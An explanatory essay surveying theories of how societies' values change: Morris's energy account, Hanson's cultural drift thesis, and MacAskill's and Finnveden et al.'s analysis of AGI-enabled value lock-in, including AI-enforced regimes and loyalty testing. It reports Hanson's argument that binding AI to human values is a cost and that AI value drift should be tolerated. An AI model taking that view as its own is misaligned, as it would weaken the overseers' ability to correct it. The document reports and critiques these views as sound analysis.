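Population growth shows how this could happen without anyone deciding on it. According to the LessWrong review, farming cut the time populations took to double from about 10,000 years to about 2,000. At those rates, after 4,000 years there would be four times as many farmers but only a third more foragers. Foragers who disliked the farmers' way of life could refuse it and still end up a small minority. Farmers could not easily go back to foraging, because foraging on the same land would not feed as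 many people.

Researchers disagree about whether changes in values always followed changes in how people made a living. *The Expansion of Cooperation in the Neolithic* (2026) describes how, in a bad season, each early farmer would have done better by returning to hunting and gathering, although the group did best if everyone kept farming. Shavit and Sharon suggest that social pressure, perhaps from a shaman, kept people in the fields. If so, norms of cooperation came before farming and helped to cause it, whereas an earlier model by Vásárhelyi and Scheuring treats cooperation as an effect of farming. Some settled foragers also seem to have treated houses and stores as private property before anyone grew crops. These findings count against the idea that values only follow. They are still compatible with the other half of Garfinkel's reading, because a shaman who kept a village farming was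 not choosing the rule of the pharaohs that came much later.

### If human labour stopped being the source of output

If AI and robots came to do nearly all productive work, several values would lose their economic support, assuming Morris is right about why industrial societies value equality. Governments extended the vote as more people took part in creating wealth, but a state that taxed machines would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation. Mass education and equal opportunity would no longer add much to output, so excluding women or the poor would barely reduce it. Admiration for hard work would no longer be useful, and neither would the argument that large fortunes are needed to reward effort.

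Other values would be more likely to last. Nobody would gain much by forcing people to work if machines did the work better, and war would still destroy wealth. Care for children and a sense of fairness may depend more on biology than on any economy.

Conformity can still preserve a value that has lost its use, and competition removes the value only if it puts those who keep it at a disadvantage. So by Morris's logic, democracy is most at risk if elections lead to worse decisions than the alternatives, or if authoritarian states get more out of AI. He raises both possibilities in the interview with Wiblin and Harris. He says nobody yet knows whether democracies are best suited to the new technologies, and that other countries might imitate China if it did better, as many once imitated Britain. He also asks whether letting people make their own decisions would still seem wise once algorithms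 made better ones.

On Inglehart and Welzel's theory, by contrast, the outcome depends on how people share what AI produces. If people without jobs owned shares in the machines or received a generous income from the state, their children would grow up secure and should lean further towards self-expression. If people without jobs had to depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners, survival values should return.

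In his book, Morris expects today's most cherished values to stop being helpful "at some point fairly soon", after which people will drop them for a fourth set. Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, describes the two futures that Morris sketches. In one, energy use keeps growing exponentially and people turn into something post-human. In the other, civilisation collapses and people go back to older values. Ranalli thinks this leaves out the most likely cases, such as a society that runs on nuclear or renewable power and stays recognisably modern. In the interview, Morris says people today are no better placed to judge what comes next than an ordinary Briton of 300 years ago, who would have been horrified to hear that wives would go out to work and that nobody could own slaves.

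### Objections to Morris

Morris printed four responses with his lectures. In the classicist Richard Seaford's view, the idea that each age gets the thought it needs is itself ideological. Jonathan Spence, a historian of China, questions how well measurement can capture what past lives were like.

A related worry is that people can nearly always invent a use for a value after it has spread. Ranalli points out that slavery was neither universal nor necessary among farmers. Morris appeals to the low returns on farm labour, but these would be a reason to employ fewer people. Athens and Venice had strikingly modern values for farming-age societies, which Morris attributes to the extra energy they gained by trade. Ranalli finds it simpler to say that merchants need social mobility, free thinking and accountable law, however much energy they use. The LessWrong review accepts much of Morris's case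 but finds little evidence on why god-kings worked better than other forms of government. Morris concedes in the interview that the causes are open to argument, though he thinks the correlations are very strong. He also says in the book that critics will have grounds to reject his theory if other kinds of values don't show the same three-stage pattern.

The novelist Margaret Atwood asks about horse-riding pastoralists, who fit none of Morris's three stages and may have been the first to make war on a large scale. Ranalli adds that they conquered farming societies across Eurasia and ruled them with their own values, so a single society could hold two sets of values at once. According to a review on Astral Codex Ten, David Graeber and David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything*, arguing that prehistoric people lived under everything from extreme equality to chattel slavery and consciously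 chose their arrangements. Morris replies that his stages are averages, or ideal types, and that exceptions don't cancel a tendency. That is fair, but a tendency among hundreds of societies is a poor guide to a single future one, particularly if the whole world makes the next transition together.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes the most substantial objection. She distinguishes "positive values", which a society actually holds, from "real moral values", which it ought to hold, and regards the farming era as an aberration. Morris replies that this distinction is meaningless, and that the only real one is between the values everyone has through biology and the forms those values take in a given society.

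Morris claims more in his reply than his evidence supports. Bones, texts and energy estimates can help explain why farmers accepted slavery, but they have no bearing on whether farmers were right to accept it. Ranalli finds the same confusion in Morris's claim that a fair-minded observer who didn't know what position he would hold in a farming society would choose hierarchy for it. Rome was well suited to last for centuries, but someone who might be a slave there could sensibly prefer to live among the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect of the same period.

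## The view that modern culture is drifting into maladaptation

In Morris's account, competition between societies keeps values in line with circumstances. Robin Hanson thinks this competition has largely stopped correcting the norms that matter most. He argued this in the essay *Beware Cultural Drift* (Quillette, 2024) and has since developed the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

Robin Hanson came to this view through falling birth rates. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he tells the blogger Ivan that he first noticed that innovation slows to a stop in standard growth models when population declines. He then looked for the causes of low fertility and found about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and more demanding standards of parenting. He was puzzled that so many trends had gone wrong at once, and concluded that the process that normally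 corrects a culture's mistakes had broken.

### Norms that nobody can change alone

Hanson's argument concerns norms and markers of status, which conformity or law keeps nearly uniform within a culture. For example, a family can't decide by itself that twelve-year-olds should work for wages, because the law forbids it and the neighbours would be appalled. Hanson accepts that technology and business practices are improving at record rates. People can vary these individually, as when a firm tries out new software and drops it if it doesn't work.

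*Our Big Oops* compares these shared norms to the features that animals must have in common to belong to one species. A species can't experiment with those features internally, so they improve mainly because some species survive and split into new ones while others die out. Shared norms should likewise improve mainly through selection between cultures, which requires many cultures.

Hanson tells Ivan that more of today's life descends from species in fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rivers, than from species in large continuous ones. Industries with many small firms also innovate more overall than industries with a few big ones, although a big firm can spread a good idea internally more easily. He infers that selection between units matters more than improvement inside them. When Ivan asks how large the effect is in nature, Hanson calls it substantial but says he would have to go back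 to the papers. Even a large effect would only be suggestive, since habitats and industries are not cultures, and the fragmented ones differ from the others in more than their fragmentation.

Commenters on *Our Big Oops* object that cultures aren't much like species. Most biologists mark the boundary of a species by infertility, whereas ideas from any two cultures can combine. Ivan makes a similar point about firms, whose finance departments may have more in common with each other than with their own engineers. Hanson replies that one can ask of each behaviour how large a group has to change together, which might be a family, a firm, a nation or nearly the whole world. He is most worried about legal and moral norms that people want everyone to follow. This is a good answer and makes the species analogy unnecessary, but it also means that the number of cultures in the world depends on which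 norm is being considered.

### Four conditions, then and now

Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving. A car stays on the road if the driver can see ahead and steer quickly enough for the bends and the speed, and it crashes if enough of these conditions get worse together. He names four conditions for culture: variety, selection, the speed of the target, and how much cultures change from internal causes. The first three are the inputs of the moving-target model.

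| Condition | Around 1700 | Today | What supports the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | one dominant elite culture, with some national variety left | Hanson's rough count |
| Selection | frequent war, famine and plague | mainly differences in birth rates | people plainly live longer and more safely, but he has no figures for how often cultures died out |
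| Change in the environment | economy doubling about every 1,000 years | doubling in under 20 years | estimates of economic growth, which may not track how fast the best norms change |
| Change from within | too slow for one generation to notice | fast, and often deliberate | surveys of some recent norms, with nothing comparable for peasants |

In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson calls his estimates of these conditions "our primary evidence" that there may be a big problem. So the case depends on four comparisons, and only the one about economic growth has numbers that other people have worked out.

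The peasant cultures were largely self-sufficient villages of perhaps a thousand people, which empires taxed but otherwise left alone. Governments then merged them into nations by imposing common languages, measures and markets, as France did in the late nineteenth century. Over the last century, the elites of different nations have also become alike. Hanson's evidence is mostly that the ambitious young people he meets around the world all behave the same way and want him to notice that they do.

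When Ivan asked for an index of variety, Hanson said the difficulty was deciding how much weight to give each difference. He gives little weight to differences in food, clothes and holidays. Fans of *Star Trek* and fans of *Star Wars* marry, work and raise children in much the same way, so selection can't favor one group over the other. Even if a careful count found ten cultures that differ in deeper ways, he says, that would be far fewer than hundreds of thousands.

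Some readers think the trend toward cultural integration has already reversed. They point to China's rise and to online communities that now differ more from each other than Britain does from the United States. One adds that Europe's elites were also fairly uniform under Rome, under the Catholic Church and in the age of the steamship, and later fragmented each time. Hanson answers that the recent differences are shallow, and that integration has gone up and down but has clearly increased over the centuries.

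His claim that selection among cultures has weakened is more doubtful, because people can abandon a norm without dying out themselves. In 1700 a village that adopted harmful marriage customs could starve or be absorbed by its neighbours, while today, he writes, "cultures hardly ever die anymore". But as one reader notes, societies abandoned slavery without many people dying.

In *Why Modernist Value Changes?*, Hanson himself describes a powerful form of cultural group selection, as defined here. He says that some societies looked like clear winners, so the rest of the world copied whatever it credited for their success, and that this is the clearest cause of an overall direction in modern cultural change. This selection operated on a huge scale during the period when he thinks selection was failing. He could reply that it made societies alike, leaving fewer differences for selection to act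 on. People also still copy elites, but he thinks the signs they use to recognise elites are drifting too.

Hanson dates the rise in deliberate cultural change to about 1900, when modernist artists and thinkers began to seek it. High schools and colleges brought young people together, and youth movements became a main channel for new values. In surveys he has run, the young won at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old. He objects that these movements don't choose their causes based on what their society needs to survive.

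Hanson collected 16 possible causes of people's trust in such movements and had poll respondents and six AI language models rank them. The respondents ranked the loss of supernatural belief first, with growing confidence in reason close behind. Hanson concludes that people saw rapid progress in technology, credited it to reasoning when much of it came from trial and error, and then trusted reasoning to redesign their norms as well. The respondents weren't historians, whom he says he couldn't afford to poll, and the language models' rankings differed a good deal from theirs.

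### Random drift and the pull of human nature

Hanson thinks norms can go wrong in two ways, one of which is a random walk. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he suggests that modern people increasingly inherit abstract goals instead of specific rituals. They have to infer these goals from how others behave, and each person infers something slightly different. The errors would tend to cancel if everyone learned from many independent examples, but much of a culture is passed on through the same few films, songs and historical events. In the neutral model's terms, a population of billions could then have a small effective size, so chance could still matter. Hanson measures neither the errors nor the number of sources.

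Culture can also drift in a predictable direction. Farming societies had to train people out of a natural tendency to be lazy, selfish and short-sighted, and when selection weakened, so did the training. This resembles the attractor model, with forager attitudes as the attractor. Hanson thinks this drift has brought more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion, self-control and fertility.

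*Staying Like Foragers* tests the theory by asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify each change as towards forager ways, towards farmer ways or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 37% went towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726, 59% and 65% in the next two centuries, and 89% in the last century. The models chose the changes as well as classifying them, and they had presumably been trained on the literature that inspired the theory. So the result shows at most that the theory fits a familiar account of Western history.

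The trend could be real without being harmful. Morris sees much the same return to equality and thinks it happened because equality made industrial societies more successful. If Morris is right, societies with these values should thrive until the way they get energy changes, whereas Hanson expects them to decline even without such a change.

Tim Tyler, who writes the blog On Memetics, rejects the word "drift". In a note on falling fertility published alongside *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), he points out that drift in biology means change without selection. He calls drift "a sideshow" and argues that the ideas behind small families are under strong selection. He calls such units of culture memes. A couple's time and money can go into raising children or into learning and passing on ideas. Now that most ideas come from outside the family, an idea can spread by diverting its holder's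 effort from children.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias likewise sees selection at several levels, with individuals or ideas gaining at the expense of the larger group. The usual remedies are policing from above, enforcement among equals, or harsher competition between groups.

Discussing his essay on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*), Hanson used "drift" for any change that comes from neither selection nor the responses to circumstances that evolution built into people. If Tyler is right, the decline in fertility isn't drift even by that definition. Hanson tells Ivan that the term is tentative and that he is looking for a better one.

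Their disagreement also affects whether having more cultures would help. If norms are drifting randomly, it would, because some cultures would drift in a good direction and grow. If ideas are spreading at their hosts' expense, more cultures would help only if they could keep those ideas out. Tyler's account more easily explains why so many of the trends that reduce fertility point the same way. For the other norms on Hanson's list, there is little evidence to decide between the two accounts.

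### The forecast and its critics

Hanson expects world population and the world economy to peak soon and then shrink, and innovation to stop. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that a little over half a century of progress at past rates remains. Societies would then become less liberal, because many had liberalised to keep up with innovative rivals and would no longer need to. Meanwhile, insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Jewish Haredim, would keep doubling about every twenty years and dominate within a few centuries. He says Christians took over the Roman Empire by growing at that pace for three centuries. The new majority would eventually grow rich, merge into one culture and start to drift too.

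He calls this a "straightforward projection of current trends", a phrase he says he chose to signal that the projection is naive. He thinks it is likelier than any other scenario described in the same detail, but still not very likely. His more alarming passages suggest a much stronger claim.

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the blog Nothing Human, Ivan argues that the halt in innovation is the weakest step in Hanson's argument. Hanson relies on models by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results "are not a forecast". Boyd, whose work underlies much of Hanson's thinking, believes that modern research depends less on population size than village tinkering did, because specialised institutions now do the research. He would worry about a population of 100,000 but not about one in the billions. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Ivan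 also doubts that population size explains much of the history of innovation, because a single unusual culture, Britain's before and during the Industrial Revolution, made such a difference.

The insular groups may not be able to inherit the world either. Some readers call them parasitic on the societies that protect them. Hanson replies that both groups existed long before their neighbours pulled ahead of them technologically, though they lived less well then. Ivan suggests that large religious families have supplied the secular world with people for generations and could go on doing so. Hanson thinks that works only while there is a large, attractive secular society to join. Once that society has shrunk, he expects people who leave the Amish to be somewhat less strict than the Amish, but he sees nothing that would lead them to become engineers.

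The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and close friend of Hanson's, recorded a conversation with him on these questions and announced it in *Hanson-Caplan*. According to a reader's comment there, Caplan assumed that the culture of rich Western democracies is winning because it is better, which the reader thinks is incompatible with Hanson's forecast. Both men could be right for a time, since a culture can gain converts faster than low birth rates shrink it, but they disagree about whether the converts will keep coming.

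The LessWrong post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if a liberal culture dies out and the Amish replace it, selection between cultures is working as it should, and only people who value liberal culture have reason to mind. They could state their worry without a theory of cultural evolution, by pointing out that fertility is falling among liberals and that the number of people in illiberal groups is rising. Hanson replied that he does mean things "we value" about our culture, and that Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its replacement. He uses the outside view to show people who value their culture that it is under threat.

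The theory adds to the simpler worry by implying that higher birth rates wouldn't be enough, because other norms would go on deteriorating. But this part of the theory has the least support. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson lists 32 trends that might be maladaptive, including the abolition of slavery, more schooling, more democracy, longer laws and greater tolerance of mental problems, and asks poll respondents which ones are. For most of these trends, nobody has shown any effect on a society's survival. Hanson told Rutt that he has little confidence about any single change and is guessing that together they are bad. A reader in another comment thread thinks most of what Hanson calls drift is a move from irrational norms to rational ones.

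### What counts as adaptive

Critics also accuse Hanson of using "adaptive" in several senses without saying so. According to a reader's comment on his proposals for AI, the word sometimes describes a culture that is good at spreading, by whatever means, and sometimes one that gives its members many descendants. When Hanson writes about AI, it can also describe a system that earns its owner enough money to be worth copying. These senses often conflict, as in rich market societies that attract imitators but have low birth rates.

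In an earlier reply to a similar question under *Our Big Oops*, Hanson wrote that people are biological and that their lineage soon ends without adaptive behaviour, so anyone with goals for the distant future needs their lineage to survive. This explains why survival matters, but it leaves open whether the lineage has to be biological. If the long-term goal is for people to keep practising open inquiry, which Hanson says he values most, students can carry it on as well as children can, and low fertility is a danger only if a society also fails to recruit new members.

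Another reader asks what the AI systems would be adapting to. Markets would select among AI cultures, but those cultures would also be changing the markets, so they would have no fixed standard to meet.

### Hanson's remedies

Hanson has considered bringing back poverty or war, slowing economic growth, and breaking the world into dozens of insular cultures as remedies for cultural drift. He regards collapse and fragmentation as terrible or infeasible. Subsidising new communities wouldn't do much unless they were insular, because the children of unconventional parents go to college and join the mainstream culture. He would like societies to be more tolerant of cults, but recognises that people dislike them.

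Hanson's list also includes a return to the norms of 1700. *Against The Cultural Christianity Argument*, an Astral Codex Ten essay that isn't about Hanson, argues that the Christianity of 1700 already decayed into modernity once, so a revived version would probably do the same. The sects that escaped this decay were much stricter, and the essay calls them "neither clearly scaleable nor entirely desirable".

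More radically, he suggests letting profit-seeking firms run things that culture now controls. His examples include governments run for profit and orphanages that could sell the children they raise once those children turn 18, which laws against slavery forbid. He knows most people hate the idea. Such firms would have a strong incentive to find norms that work, but they would choose norms for profit, and a society could survive this way while losing much of what made it worth saving.

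His favourite remedy is futarchy, a form of government he invented in which betting markets estimate which policies would best achieve a community's chosen goals. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he proposes giving perhaps 30% of the weight to a long-term goal that people could treat as sacred and that a collapsing civilisation couldn't reach, such as a million people living in space. People would be ashamed to abandon a sacred goal, even when it required sacrifices they might not make for an ordinary one. The other 70% would go to things like peace, income and leisure.

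He would practise on companies first. He says that firms stay in the S&P 500 index of large American companies for less than twenty years on average, mostly because their cultures deteriorate. He adds that two-thirds of attempts to change a firm's culture fail, even though chief executives have a lot of power and strong incentives to succeed. One reader offers a simpler explanation for the decline, which is that firms that reach the index have usually been lucky and their luck doesn't last.

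By July 2026, Hanson had settled on deliberately steering culture as the general approach. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, build governments able to do it, and come to value adaptation more, which he considers the hardest of these tasks. Futarchy has had only small trials so far. A government would also need to know which norms help a society survive, and Hanson admits that even the best experts have little idea how policy could change culture to prevent a collapse. Markets can combine what people know about this, but so far people know very little. Ivan felt that every solution was blocked, usually by a value that people hold sacred.

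### Digital minds

AI could remove the shortage of workers and inventors, and Hanson accepts that innovation would continue if human-level AI arrived early enough. But he expects digital minds to learn their norms from a culture, as people do, so their values could drift too.

He applies the same conditions to digital minds. Selection would be much stronger, because firms could make digital minds faster than the economy grew, and competition would push their wages down to subsistence. Their environment would also change faster, with an economy that might double every few months. Cheap communication would tend to merge their cultures, though different groups might handle the move from humans to machines differently, which would create some variety. He sees no reason for their cultures to drift internally at a much different rate from human ones. Only selection clearly improves, and he told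 Ivan that this may not be enough.

Selection could improve digital minds' norms only if those minds were free to form their own cultures. Laws that bound them to human values would prevent that, so they would drift along with everyone else. Hanson calls this a "neglected cost of AI safety efforts", and thinks people should tolerate changes in AI's values as they would tolerate changes in their descendants' values.

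In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is somewhat more hopeful. People resist letting markets run human life, but mostly accept letting markets run AI. He thinks this could fail if people loved AI so much that they gave it rights that shielded it from competition, or feared it so much that they forced it to follow human culture. He hopes for a middle attitude in which people see AI as "neither sacred nor Satanic".

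Respondents to Hanson's own poll ranked competing AI on subsistence wages as the worst of eight possible fixes. A reader asks why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson's proposal might sustain a growing and inventive civilisation, but it doesn't ensure that this civilisation would keep the open inquiry he set out to save. Markets would preserve inquiry among digital minds to the extent that it was profitable, and he told Ivan he isn't convinced that capitalism favours open inquiry about abstract things.

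## The view that advanced AI could fix values in place

Hanson fears that values will keep changing with nothing to correct them, while the philosopher William MacAskill fears that they will stop changing. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that present values are contingent, meaning that history could easily have produced different ones. He also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do almost all the intellectual work people do, could let those in power when it arrives preserve their values indefinitely. The first claim makes the second more alarming, because if every society ended up with much the same values, it would matter less whose values AGI preserved.

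### Would slavery have ended anyway?

MacAskill's main evidence for contingency is the abolition of slavery. He relies on the historian Christopher Brown, whom Rob Wiblin interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Brown says people had long challenged particular practices, as the friar Bartolomé de las Casas did when he disputed Spain's right to enslave Native Americans. But no movement tried to end slavery everywhere before the eighteenth century. A small group of London activists began campaigning against the slave trade in the late 1780s. Within a few years, people across Britain were petitioning Parliament and boycotting slave-grown sugar (Wyman-McCarthy 2023, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*). Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

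Brown thinks a British movement against slavery was very unlikely to arise. Most Britons sensed that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. The American Revolution, with its talk of slavery and freedom, made the issue political, and the loss of the colonies led Britons to ask what their empire was for. Evangelicals hoped the cause would make piety fashionable, and Quakers hoped it would strengthen their identity as a denomination. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses how peculiar the moment was, while MacAskill puts more weight on the choices of activists.

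Luck also helped at the end. A ministry friendly to abolition took office in 1806 for reasons unrelated to slavery and lasted only a year. The Reform Act of 1832 produced a Parliament more open to abolitionists, though that wasn't its purpose. Wiblin suggests that a movement that keeps trying until politics happens to favour it doesn't depend much on luck, and Brown agrees. He thinks the contingent part was that the movement began at all, and that once it existed, some legislative attack on slavery became far more likely.

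Leon Ablan (2024) sorts most accounts of British abolition into two camps, one crediting selfless campaigners and the other economics. The economic camp follows Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain's Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and that slavery had helped to finance British industry, which no longer needed it. In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher replied that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to act against the country's economic interests.

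Most specialists now reject the claim about falling profits. Even Berg and Hudson, who seem to side with Williams, write that the sugar trade stayed "strong and profitable" up to 1833 and beyond, according to *Empires Featured Slavery*, History Reclaimed's hostile review of their book. Drescher's *Antislavery Debates* (2011) names S. H. H. Carrington and D. B. Ryden among the remaining dissenters.

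The claim that industry no longer needed slavery has held up better. Wright (2020) applies it to the United States, where cotton prices returned to their pre-war level after abolition, which suggests that cheap cotton didn't require slaves. But slaveholders can keep profiting from slavery after the wider economy stops needing it, and Brown knows of no case in the Americas in which they gave up slavery because it became unprofitable. Machines also wouldn't have replaced every slave, since many were domestic servants, and some in ancient Greece worked in banking or managed workshops.

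Industrialisation may have mattered more by changing who had power. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Industrialising parishes sent more of them. To test whether industry was the cause, they predicted where it would grow from coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills. Manufacturers were the largest group of signatories on an 1806 Manchester petition, and they tended to sign first.

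Figueroa and Fouka also found that industrialist MPs were more likely than others to vote against slavery in 1833. Only one of them had links to plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests. But self-interest doesn't fully explain the votes, because titled MPs were if anything less favourable to abolition than the merchants, even though only 7% of titled MPs had links to slave ownership. Industrialists also spoke more about harm and fairness, including in debates unrelated to slavery.

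This makes abolition look somewhat less accidental than Brown suggests, because an industrialising country was likely to acquire a rising class with little stake in slavery. Brown told Wiblin that if he had to explain abolition economically, he would look to the middle classes, though he finds that argument too crude. But Figueroa and Fouka compare places within one country that already had an abolitionist movement. Their results help explain where the movement found support, but can't show that industry would have created a movement without the Quakers. Abolition then spread around the world in essentially a single wave, so historians have no second, independent case to compare.

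Brown rejects the idea that growing wealth turned people against slavery. The richest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to it, and so was Rome. These examples are evidence against wealth itself as the cause, but weaker evidence against Inglehart and Welzel's theory, which depends on ordinary people growing up secure, as few Romans did. Brown also argues that the women's rights movement grew directly out of the campaign against slavery. If so, later gains in equality aren't independent evidence of a general trend.

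The essay *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, on Crooked Timber, criticizes MacAskill for crediting moral campaigners and leaving out revolution, war and the buying off of slaveholders. MacAskill does list "enslaved rebels" among those who ended slavery, but says little about them. Giving more credit to wars and revolts would hardly weaken his case for contingency, since their outcomes are at least as uncertain as those of campaigns. The abolitionist movement could well have come much later or taken another form. Brown himself says nobody can settle whether slavery would have survived into the present.

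### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. Before lock-in, such an observer would be uncertain about the long-run form of some feature of the world, and afterwards would see a real chance of only a much smaller set of outcomes. Global value lock-in means that all powerful actors hold values from such a reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any others.

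This definition covers rulers who could change their laws but never will, whereas a definition based on whether change is possible might miss them. It also includes human extinction. A drawback is that it treats a rash decision the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries.

MacAskill prefers to talk about path-dependence. An outcome is path-dependent if it could easily have been different had earlier events gone another way. He is interested in path-dependent outcomes that last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make it better or worse. He treats lock-in as an extreme degree of path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. For example, either the United States or China might dominate the world after AGI. Even if the winner's government later changed beyond recognition, so that its present values were not fixed, which country won could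 still affect how well the future goes.

### Storing values and carrying them out

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Writing preserves too little detail, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system could instead discuss difficult cases at length with an institution's founders, and the institution would then store the whole system and consult it when needed. The institution might also be able to store a digital copy of a founder's brain.

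Digital copies can avoid the errors that build up when people learn from one another. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage between checks. If an institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance of a wrong reading falls to about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. Repairing the damaged copies after each check stops errors from accumulating. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a single disaster could damage every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places.

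The institution would then have to act on the stored values. If developers solved the alignment problem, meaning they could make AI reliably pursue the goals they intend, AI systems could do this work without the personal ambitions that human officials have. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Other fresh copies would supervise long-running systems, test their loyalty in simulations and reset them if necessary.

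### Removing what brought down past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues then ask why past governments failed to last. One reason is that leaders die and their successors have other ideas. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems wouldn't age, and medicine might stop rulers from ageing too. But Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's finding that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power in some other way first.

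Foreign rivals are another danger to a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost the Second World War. Rivals can also weaken a regime by example, as when Soviet party members saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A world government would have no such rivals.

Revolts often succeed because soldiers or officials join them or stand aside. A regime whose army and police were loyal AI systems wouldn't have that weakness. It could also have an AI system watch every citizen, though Finnveden and colleagues doubt that it would need to.

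New technologies and ideas have also changed values. Printing, for example, helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop once people had invented everything important. Long before then, a regime with overwhelming power could survive inventions that favoured other values. It could also keep its AI systems away from arguments that might change their values, or even halt philosophy.

The regime could do this only if AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and if someone solves alignment. The regime must also have unchallenged military and economic power and want to keep it. Alignment is easier here than in general, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant regime could ban rival AI systems that are harder to control. Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but they are less sure about alignment and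 about keeping goals stable. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could manage that by stagnating, whereas over billions of years it might meet aliens.

The view that advanced AI could lock in values does not imply that lock-in is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution that they couldn't later change, and perhaps most people would come to similar moral views if they reflected for long enough. On the other hand, values might stabilize without much deliberate effort if people stopped dying, there was little left to invent, and AI systems served any goal equally well.

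### MacAskill's other routes

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which MacAskill wrote for the research group Forethought, starts from AGI-enforced constitutions like these and adds other ways early choices could last. Even this route doesn't require a single ruler, since two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them. An immortal dictator could also fill the government with copies of himself, as MacAskill imagines Stalin doing in the 1950s.

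People will probably also be able to design their successors, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AI. A dictator who did so wouldn't need secret police, because citizens would support the regime by design. Values could also become fixed in a free society if each generation gave its successors its own morals, because cohort replacement would no longer produce new values. People might even edit themselves. A zealot could choose to be incapable of doubting his religion, and others might give in to social pressure to make themselves unable to abandon a respectable opinion.

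Space settlement could have lasting effects without anyone trying to control the future. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Later trade could change who owned what, but the first division would still have a strong influence.

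MacAskill also expects fewer disruptions. Better forecasting would save rulers from mistakes, and floods or epidemics would be less likely to bring them down. A government able to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It means the decisive moment could come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

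Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. A one-third drop would reduce the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, by only about 18%, so even on his view most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. The figure of a third is his personal judgement, and he shows no calculation for it.

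### Can a system learn without changing its goals?

Error correction protects stored data, but a system that acts in the world also has to learn. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn anything without affecting them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that the same may be true of AGI, in which case new experience could shift its goals. The concepts that define a goal might also change in meaning as the system learned more.

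Finnveden and colleagues propose relying on the institution instead of on any single system. If copies of a system drift in random directions, a majority vote will cancel most of the drift. If evidence or reasoning leads every copy to the same new conclusion, a vote won't help, and somebody has to decide whether the copies have drifted or learned something. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving a faithful summary of the new view to a copy that hasn't been through the same experience, and asking whether the view breaks a rule that copy never wanted broken. They would also present the same arguments to several copies in different orders, because a sound judgement shouldn't depend on the order.

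These tests would catch some errors, but they could also reject real discoveries. An eighteenth-century slaveholder who heard a summary of modern morality would probably have concluded that his descendants had been corrupted. An institution that always sided with the original copy could keep its values fixed, but only by refusing to learn anything that counted against them. That may deter sensible people from building such an institution, though fanatics could still build one.

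### Would anyone have enough power?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change, and so do the values built into software. He can also easily imagine a world of competing immortals. He thinks only one of the book's scenarios could give a single power lasting control, the one in which an AI system rapidly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen.

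MacAskill gives a partial reply in his later essay. If AI speeds up its own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive for a country or an alliance. If nobody gained such a lead, treaties and easily defended territory could still make early choices last. But each argument depends on a further assumption. The second assumes that defence will keep its advantage, yet attackers eventually overcame the advantage that defenders had in the ages of castles and of trench warfare.

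A reader of MacAskill's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asks what would happen if several immortal powers with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection would presumably continue among them, and some might choose to create successors unlike themselves. Competition would then shape the outcome and might erode what people care about instead of preserving it.

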